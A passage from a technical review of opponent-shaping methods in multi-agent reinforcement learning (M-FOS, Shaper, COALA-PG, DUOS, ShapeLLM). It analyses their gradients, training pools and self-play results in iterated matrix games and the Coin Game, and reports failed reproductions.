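Within a meta-episode, M-FOS credits an early choice of policy with all of the learner's later returns, including the effects of the copy's responses and of the learner's own later changes. LOLA leaves out much of this. The outer training discounts each further episode by 1 per cent, so the hundredth still has 37 per cent of the weight of the first. As in the other shaping methods with separate parameters, only the returns to the learner's own seat count.

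The outer updates are a different matter. Let U(θ, θ′) be the return over a whole meta-episode of a player with meta-policy θ against one with meta-policy θ′. With exact gradients and λ = 0, the two copies would follow

θ ← θ + αU₁(θ, θ′) and θ′ ← θ′ + αU₁(θ′, θ).

This is naive learning, with meta-policies in place of policies. Each copy treats the other's meta-policy as fixed, although both change. The missing term is

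αU₂(θ, θ′) · U₁₂(θ′, θ),

which would count how one copy's meta-policy affects what the other's learns next. It is LOLA's shaping term one level up. The edge of the effective episode has moved from the next learning step to the end of the meta-episode, but it still exists.

The one-round prisoner's dilemma shows that the missing term can matter. When M-FOS copies play it 100 times and see each other's previous policies, the meta-game is itself an iterated dilemma, with whole episodes as its rounds. Let ρ be the amount by which one copy raises its next probability of cooperating for each unit of cooperation from the other. Cooperating more then changes the other copy's total return in proportion to

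−1 + 2 × 0.99ρ.

If ρ is below about 0.505, the outer updates lead to defection, and they contain no term that would raise ρ to influence what the copy will learn. The schedule can't help either, because a naive learner in the one-round game moves toward defection whatever its opponent does. M-FOS therefore gains nothing by reciprocating and enters self-play as a defector. By this calculation, M-FOS copies would end in mutual defection even though reciprocal meta-policies could sustain cooperation. A third level of learning could account for the outer updates, but its own updates would have the same gap.

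Lu and colleagues write that M-FOS "is consistent in self-play", unlike methods that treat a copy as a naive learner. This is true within a meta-episode, since the returns come from play against the actual copy and not from a forecast of it. The consistency does not extend across outer updates, because each copy's gradient is computed as if the other had stopped learning. M-FOS also does not meet the stricter condition that Willi and colleagues set for consistent LOLA, in which each update rule must be the correct shaping response to the other.

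The remaining error is milder than LOLA's, however, because the assumption that the copy is fixed becomes true if both meta-policies stop changing. LOLA's error persists even after the learners stop changing. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, each first-order LOLA rider keeps predicting that the other is about to reduce its force by 0.07, which never happens. In M-FOS, the missing term mainly affects which equilibrium the copies reach, and the schedule determines that equilibrium.

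A meta-policy that could tell which episode it was in would also have an incentive to defect at the end of a meta-episode, because nothing after the last episode counts. The network for the matrix games receives only the last two policies as input, not the episode number, but the recurrent meta-policy in the Coin Game could learn to count episodes.

### Memory and larger games

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory that a shaper needs. "History" covers the current episode and lets the shaper reward or punish recent moves. "Context" covers earlier episodes and shows how the opponent is learning. M-FOS uses a separate network for each, and its context reaches back only one episode. The paper's method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network for both and keeps its memory until the meta-episode ends.

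Context, the memory Shaper keeps between episodes, helps when an opponent stops learning. In one test, the naive learner stopped updating after two episodes, so the best response from then on was to stop shaping it and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper scored −0.8 per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was erased between episodes.

A larger test used a grid world where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then meet to play a prisoner's dilemma with the mix they hold. The scores are per episode against a naive learner.

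| Method | Own score | Naive learner's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Two naive learners | 5.6 | 5.6 |

M-FOS needed evolution strategies to achieve much in this game. These methods randomly perturb the whole network and move it toward the variants that scored well. With reinforcement learning, M-FOS did only slightly better than naive learning.

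Khan and colleagues then paired the trained shapers with each other, without further parameter updates. Two M-FOS players scored 16.3 each, about as well as two Shaper players at 16.5, although neither method had trained against copies. When M-FOS played Shaper, the scores fell to 5.1 and 7.3. The M-FOS pair's success seems to conflict with the matrix game results, where M-FOS copies that had trained only on naive learners scored poorly. A likely reason is that M-FOS had not learned extortion in the grid world, where the naive learners earned more than it did, so its copies came into less conflict.

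The same study weakens the evidence from the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues call the original M-FOS results on that game very preliminary, and they found that a shaper with no memory did as well as Shaper. The positions of players and coins often reveal who just took which coin, so an agent can retaliate without memory. A skilled shaper can also collect every coin before a new opponent reaches one, which prevents the opponent from learning.

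Meulemans and colleagues found a separate problem in how M-FOS learns from sampled games. A naive learner averages its update over many games played in parallel, so any one game has little influence on its next policy. According to their reading of the published code, M-FOS does not scale down the current episode's return to account for this averaging, so it overweights that return by a factor equal to the number of parallel games. With the 512 games used in the Coin Game, later episodes would remain inside the effective episode but contribute very little to M-FOS's update. The iterated dilemma results use exact returns and do not have this problem.

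### How much experience the meta-game needs

Training in the iterated dilemma takes 1,024 outer updates of 4,096 meta-episodes each, or about 4.2 million meta-episodes, for policies of only five numbers. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied how this requirement grows. They replaced the continuous meta-game with a grid of possible policies and used a learning algorithm with known guarantees. Their upper bound on the experience needed to get close to the best meta-policy grows exponentially with the numbers of players and state-action pairs in the underlying game.

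The reason is the number of meta-states. A meta-state in Fung and colleagues' version contains every player's value for each action in each situation. Two players with two actions in each of the five situations of the iterated dilemma have 20 values, and allowing ten levels for each would give 10²⁰ meta-states. This version needed too much computer memory even for one-round matching pennies, so the experimenters tested a simpler one whose state is a short record of past moves. The theory predicts that each extra round in the record multiplies the experience needed by 16, and experiments with records of two to four rounds were consistent with this.

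M-FOS uses neural networks, which can generalise between similar policies, so it does not have to visit every cell of such a grid. The guarantee also covers only the shaping of naive learners, and Fung and colleagues leave meta-self-play to future work. Extending the guarantee to meta-self-play would require a different kind of proof, because a copy's meta-policy changes with every outer update, which changes the meta-game the learner faces.

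## Training against a mixture of copies and simpler learners: COALA-PG, language models and DUOS

The M-FOS schedule begins with naive learners and ends with copies. Meulemans and colleagues instead kept both kinds of opponent in the training pool throughout. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, the shapers learned to cooperate with each other, which they had failed to do when the pool contained only shapers.

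### How many naive learners a pool needs

In that experiment, a shaper kept the same policy for a whole meta-episode. When two shapers met, neither had any learning to influence, so each followed the naive gradient V₁(x, y). Only the games against naive learners contributed a shaping term. The shaper's update was a weighted average of the gradients from the two kinds of game.

The simplified iterated dilemma shows why the weights matter. Suppose that a fraction n of a shaper's opponents are naive learners and the rest are copies, and that every probability starts at ½. The naive gradient is again −γ/2 for both a and b, and the shaping term of ±4γη now applies only against naive learners. The totals are

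γ(4nη − ½) for a and −γ(4nη + ½) for b.

If η = ¼ and these gradients stay constant, a will be n/(n + ½) by the time b has fallen to 0. With 75 per cent naive learners, a reaches 0.6, which is above the 0.52 threshold at which cooperating with the shaper becomes the better choice. From then on, copies also gain by cooperating with each other. With 25 per cent, a falls to 0.33 and the copies end up defecting. The outcome changes at about 54 per cent naive learners, or 27 per cent if η = ½. These figures are rough, because the gradients change as the policies do. The experiments don't show where the outcome changes, since they compare one mixed pool with pools of a single kind.

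Naive learners also stop constant defection from being an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues found that when every shaper in a mixed pool always defects, each shaper's gradient still raises its chance of cooperating in one situation, after it has defected and its opponent has cooperated. Rewarding the opponent's cooperation in this way teaches naive learners to cooperate. Shapers that started with about a 1 per cent chance of cooperating in every situation first learned to shape naive learners, and later to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed pool either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but the policies that replace it still cooperate fully with each other.

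### Why LOLA needs no naive learners

LOLA learners cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma even though they train only against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by noting that LOLA computes its gradient against a simulated naive learner, which starts from the copy's current parameters. After one predicted step, the simulated learner still behaves much like the copy, so the gradient combines the incentive to shape a learner with the incentive to cooperate with another shaper.

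They tested this by making LOLA predict more steps. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked 20 steps ahead earned little. By then the simulated learner had moved so far from the copy that only the incentive to shape was left. One of the resulting policies, held fixed, extorted a new naive learner, so the low returns came from two extortioners playing each other rather than from unconditional defection.

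Adding the naive gradient against the real copy improved the returns. The learners didn't need it with one or two predicted steps, but with 20 steps it got 60 per cent of the weight. Meulemans and colleagues report similar results for a LOLA learner that plays itself, but don't show the data.

### COALA-PG

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) extends the mixed pool to neural networks that learn from sampled games. The agent is a recurrent network that keeps its memory across all episodes of a meta-episode and updates its weights only when the meta-episode ends. A naive learner has the same type of network, but it resets its memory at the start of each episode and updates its weights between episodes. The agent isn't told which type of opponent it faces and has to infer this from the play.

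When a naive learner averages its update over B parallel games, one action has only about 1/B of its usual effect on that update, but the changed update then affects the next episode of all B games. COALA-PG accounts for both facts by multiplying the log-probability gradient of each action by

(1/B) × [rest of this episode's return in the same game + returns of all later episodes in all B games]

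and adding up the results over all actions and games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this gives the true gradient of the agent's average return over the meta-episode. It needs no second derivatives and no access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

Against a copy, the parallel games are independent because the copy doesn't change its weights between episodes. An action therefore gets credit only for later rewards in its own game, where the copy may remember it. The effective episode ends with the meta-episode whether the opponent is a naive learner or a copy, but the agent influences later rewards through the naive learner's weights or the copy's memory.

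In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, four COALA-PG agents trained together. Each faced a naive learner 75 per cent of the time and one of the other three agents otherwise, so no agent trained against its own parameters. A meta-episode had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, with 16 games in parallel. The agents learned to cooperate with each other and to extort naive learners. They defected when the pool had no naive learners. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected even in the mixed pool, because that rule gives too much weight to the current episode.

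The payoffs in these experiments are 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In another test, the COALA-PG agents faced M-FOS agents and naive learners but not each other. COALA-PG scored 0.850 and M-FOS 0.853, so the M-FOS agents learned to cooperate once the other shapers used a better rule.

A harder test was CleanUp-lite, in which two players share an orchard and a river. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so each player benefits if the other does the cleaning. A player can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps. When playing each other, COALA-PG agents earned more, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the earlier model-free methods. Naive learners would have taken too long to learn this game from scratch, so each one started with the current parameters of one of the COALA-PG agents. They therefore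 had the same parameters as a shaper but a different learning rule, much like the simulated opponents in LOLA.

### Adaptation within a single episode

COALA-PG still trains against opponents that update their weights between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with fixed memory-one policies, each defined by five random probabilities. An agent plays half of its games against these policies and half against another learning agent. Each game is a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the agent's recurrent network remembers all the earlier rounds. As before, the agent is not told which kind of opponent it faces.

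To do well against an unknown fixed policy, the agent must learn from the early rounds how its opponent behaves and adjust its play. This is called in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes within the episode while its weights stay the same. To another agent, an in-context learner looks like a very fast naive learner.

This makes shaping part of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If cooperating in round 10 makes a copy cooperate more in rounds 20 to 100, the resulting rewards all fall within the same episode, so a standard policy gradient already includes them without a term for the copy's learning step. The copy's weight updates happen later, outside the effective episode.

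Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent and adapt within a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion.
3. They let two such extortioners train against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and their weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.

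The experiments used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the coming actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely, and retrains the network on the resulting games.

With either method, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learning agent, or if the experimenters kept the mixed pool but told them at the start who they were playing, so they didn't need to infer it. The second result is better evidence that in-context learning matters. Removing the fixed policies is a less clean test for the predictive method, because Weis and colleagues also changed its initial training data from games between memory-one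 policies to random moves.

The A2C results were less stable. In the third stage, pairs of A2C extortioners moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The A2C agent in the second stage had earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen opponent, compared with about 0.9 for the predictive agent. Weis and colleagues think it may have found a complicated strategy specific to that opponent instead of regular extortion.

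### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies model-free shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, but each has its own trainable weights. The prompt describes the payoffs and the result of the previous round, and the model replies with a single token that stands for a move.

A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games in parallel. The naive model updates its weights after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total return. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of each of the four results during the trial, which gives it some information about how its opponent is changing.

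The table shows the average payoff per round in games played after training. In the dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4.

| Game | Two naive models, each | Shaper | Shaper's naive opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
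| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The naive model in the dilemma ended up cooperating almost every round with a shaper that almost always defected, even though always defecting would have earned the naive model at least 1 per round. In the Stag Hunt, shaping helped both players. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, but every run with a shaper reached joint stag.

The extra information in the prompt doesn't explain these results. When one of two naive models got the counts for the current episode only, the dilemma still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the better-informed model at first seemed to have an advantage, scoring 2.60 against 1.38. But when the experimenters changed the letters that stood for its opponent's moves, which altered the opponent's initial play, the better-informed model scored 1.00 and its opponent 3.00.

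The study never paired two shapers, in training or in testing, so it doesn't show how a shaper would treat a copy of itself. The shaper's tactic in Chicken was to refuse to swerve, and two copies that both did this would crash and get −5 each.

### LOQA and Advantage Alignment

At the other extreme, LOQA and Advantage Alignment train in self-play. Both shape the opponent through estimates of its values, as Lee and colleagues describe them. Weis and colleagues group them, less accurately, with the methods that differentiate through an opponent's update. LOQA assumes that the opponent prefers actions with a higher estimated value, and calculates how the learner's own policy changes those estimates. Advantage Alignment raises the probability of actions that benefit the opponent if the game has gone well for the learner so far. Neither has to predict how the opponent's parameters will change.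 Like LOLA, both build the incentive to reciprocate into the update, so they don't need naive learners in the training pool to provide it.

### DUOS, a learned update rule

In DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), Lee and colleagues train a neural network to serve as the update rule instead of designing one themselves. The agent has a policy network, which selects its moves, and a separate rule network, which determines how the policy should change.

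In the iterated dilemma, the rule updates the policy after every match of 20 rounds. A memory-one policy distinguishes five situations, and the rule's input includes how often each one arose, how often the opponent cooperated there, the agent's probability of cooperating and its average reward. The rule also receives the agent's own payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, and the program adjusts the policy network to match. The rule has no access to the opponent's parameters, policy, payoffs or learning rule. Its weights stay fixed after training.

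Training runs over lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from random policies. The objective is a weighted average of the agent's returns over the lifetime, with the starting policy counting about 16 times as much as the final one, which favors rules that learn quickly.

Lee and colleagues avoid the exploding gradients of a long unroll by using a likelihood-ratio gradient, which applies the idea behind REINFORCE to updates instead of moves. The program adds random noise to every update the rule proposes. It plays four lifetimes from each pair of starting policies and compares the returns that follow each update with the average from the other three lifetimes. Updates that led to higher returns become more likely. The calculation never differentiates through the game or the opponent's learning.

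In the first stage of training, self-play and naive learners each get 40 per cent of the weight. The remaining 20 per cent is split equally between opponents that almost always cooperate and opponents that almost always defect. Six further rounds add opponents trained to exploit the current rule, and the share of self-play falls to 30 per cent.

Two copies of the finished rule cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4 per cent of rounds by the final match, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting on a cooperator, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round over the lifetime and the naive learner averaged 0.90.

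DUOS achieved this by changing its policy as the naive learner changed. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test but held DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match onward, the naive learner eventually cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The same trained rule produced both exploitation and cooperation, whereas the M-FOS experiments used a separately trained meta-policy for each type of opponent.

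The copies in this test share the rule network's weights, but their policies start from different random values. Rules from different training runs, which have different weights, also learned to cooperate with each other in much the same way. DUOS therefore doesn't need an exact copy to cooperate, although all of these rules had the same training procedure and objective.

### Which return the copies were trained on

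That objective limits what the cooperation shows. In self-play training, Lee and colleagues credit each copy with the mean of the two copies' returns. Against every other opponent, the agent gets credit only for its own return. Let U(φ, φ′) be the lifetime return of an agent whose rule network has weights φ against one with weights φ′. In self-play the two copies have the same weights, so the mean return has the gradient

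U₁(φ, φ) + U₂(φ, φ).

DUOS applies the joint gradient to update rules instead of policies. A change that transfers reward from one copy to the other leaves their mean reward unchanged, so training gives DUOS no incentive to exploit its copy.

The one-round dilemma shows how this credit interacts with the share of copies. Suppose that a learner can't tell its opponents apart and that copies make up a fraction s of them. With credit for the mean return against copies, its gradient is

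s(a + b) + (1 − s)a = a + sb = −1 + 2s.

If the learner were credited only with its own return, the gradient would be −1 for any share of copies s. The share of copies thus plays the same role as Kundu and colleagues' similarity score. At DUOS's share of 40 per cent, the gradient is −0.2, which still favours defection. DUOS can avoid this in the repeated game because the opponent's moves help it distinguish a copy from a naive learner.

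The table compares the training pools by how the resulting copies behave in the iterated dilemma.

| Training | Share of copies | Return credited against copies | Play between copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-FOS, naive learners only | 0% | None | Mostly defection |
| COALA-PG, mixed pool | 25% | Own | Cooperation |
| In-context learners, mixed pool | 50% | Own | Cooperation |
| M-FOS, meta-self-play | 0%, rising to 100% | Own | Cooperation |
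| COALA-PG or in-context learners alone | 100% | Own | Defection |
| DUOS | 40%, later 30% | Mean of both | Cooperation |
| DUOS, self-play only | 100% | Mean of both | Cooperation |

The last row comes from an extra experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained DUOS entirely in self-play. Its copies fully cooperated by the tenth match of the dilemma and also learned to cooperate in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The other methods that trained only with copies ended in defection when each agent was credited with its own return. They differ from DUOS in other ways too, but mean credit is the most likely reason DUOS's copies cooperated. Neither version of DUOS shows that self-interest alone is enough for copies to cooperate.

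M-FOS with meta-self-play is better evidence for that claim. Each learner trains on its own return, and in Lee and colleagues' runs the pairs earned 2.99 per round, where mutual cooperation gives 3. About two-thirds of their updates came from self-play. Unlike DUOS, however, M-FOS had access to its copy's policy.

### Shapers that never trained with a copy

The versions of M-FOS and Shaper (Khan and colleagues' method) in the main tournament had trained only against naive learners. Lee and colleagues also tested each method against a copy from the same training run. The scores below run from 0 for the worst tournament entrant to 1 for the best.

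| Method against its own copy | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUOS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| M-FOS | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.970 |
| Shaper | 0.327 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Naive learner | 0.031 | 0.848 | 0.101 |

In Chicken, both shapers did much worse with their copies than naive learners did with theirs. The shapers had learned to go straight and wait for the other player to give way. This works against a naive learner, against which M-FOS scored 3.91 per round out of a possible 4, but a copy doesn't give way. When M-FOS played Shaper, they scored 0.06 and 0.26 per round. A crash gives 0 and every other result gives at least 1, so they must have crashed in most rounds.

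The same training did no harm in the Stag Hunt, where hunting stag is both the way to teach a naive learner to do so and the best way to play with a copy. Leaving copies out of the pool therefore does the most damage in games where a shaper learns to profit at its opponent's expense. Meta-self-play corrected the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising M-FOS's score to 1.028, slightly above the best entrant's. Lee and colleagues did not test meta-self-play in Chicken, but the original M-FOS experiments found almost no crashes there after training with it.

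DUOS played Chicken and the Stag Hunt with a rule trained only on the dilemma. In Chicken, copies of this rule averaged 2.92 against each other, close to the 3 that each player gets if both always swerve. However, the rule did not give way to M-FOS and earned only 0.11 against it. A rule trained on Chicken did give way and earned 0.98, but this made it much easier to exploit. The two rules scored almost the same against their own copies, so self-play results do not show how a rule will handle a more aggressive shaper.

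### The limits of DUOS in the Coin Game

The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule. It distinguishes nine cases according to which kind of coin each player last collected, and multiplies the REINFORCE update in each case by a number between −1 and 1. After training, the multipliers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS was almost identical to plain REINFORCE here.

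DUOS still had the best self-play score of the tournament entrants in this game, an average reward of only 0.014 per step, but shaping can't account for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the rule limits shaping because it can only rescale an ordinary update. That can't fully explain the low score, because the version trained entirely in self-play used the same form and averaged 0.075. M-FOS with meta-self-play averaged 0.073, but two of its three runs scored well above that and the third scored below zero.

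### Failed reproductions

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether their versions of the earlier methods could reproduce the published results, and they excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment after these checks. They had set almost all of the criteria for passing in advance. LOQA learned the expected policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but its published code did not cover the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they rebuilt that experiment themselves.

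Shaper scored 2.97 in the dilemma, just below the required 3.15, and stayed in the tournament with a warning. Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for reciprocating its opponent's influence on its returns, failed all eight runs with the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its released code.

COALA-PG has no released code, so Lee and colleagues reconstructed it from the paper. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original, but it did not reproduce the cooperation in the mixed pool. It scored 0.035 on their measure of how much of the published result it recovered, below the required 0.5. They therefore entered a version trained only against naive learners, which came last in the dilemma, so that ranking doesn't show how COALA-PG agents from a mixed pool would perform. The failed reconstruction doesn't prove the original result wrong, but the main support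 for that result from another method comes from Weis and colleagues, whose team includes several of the people who developed COALA-PG.
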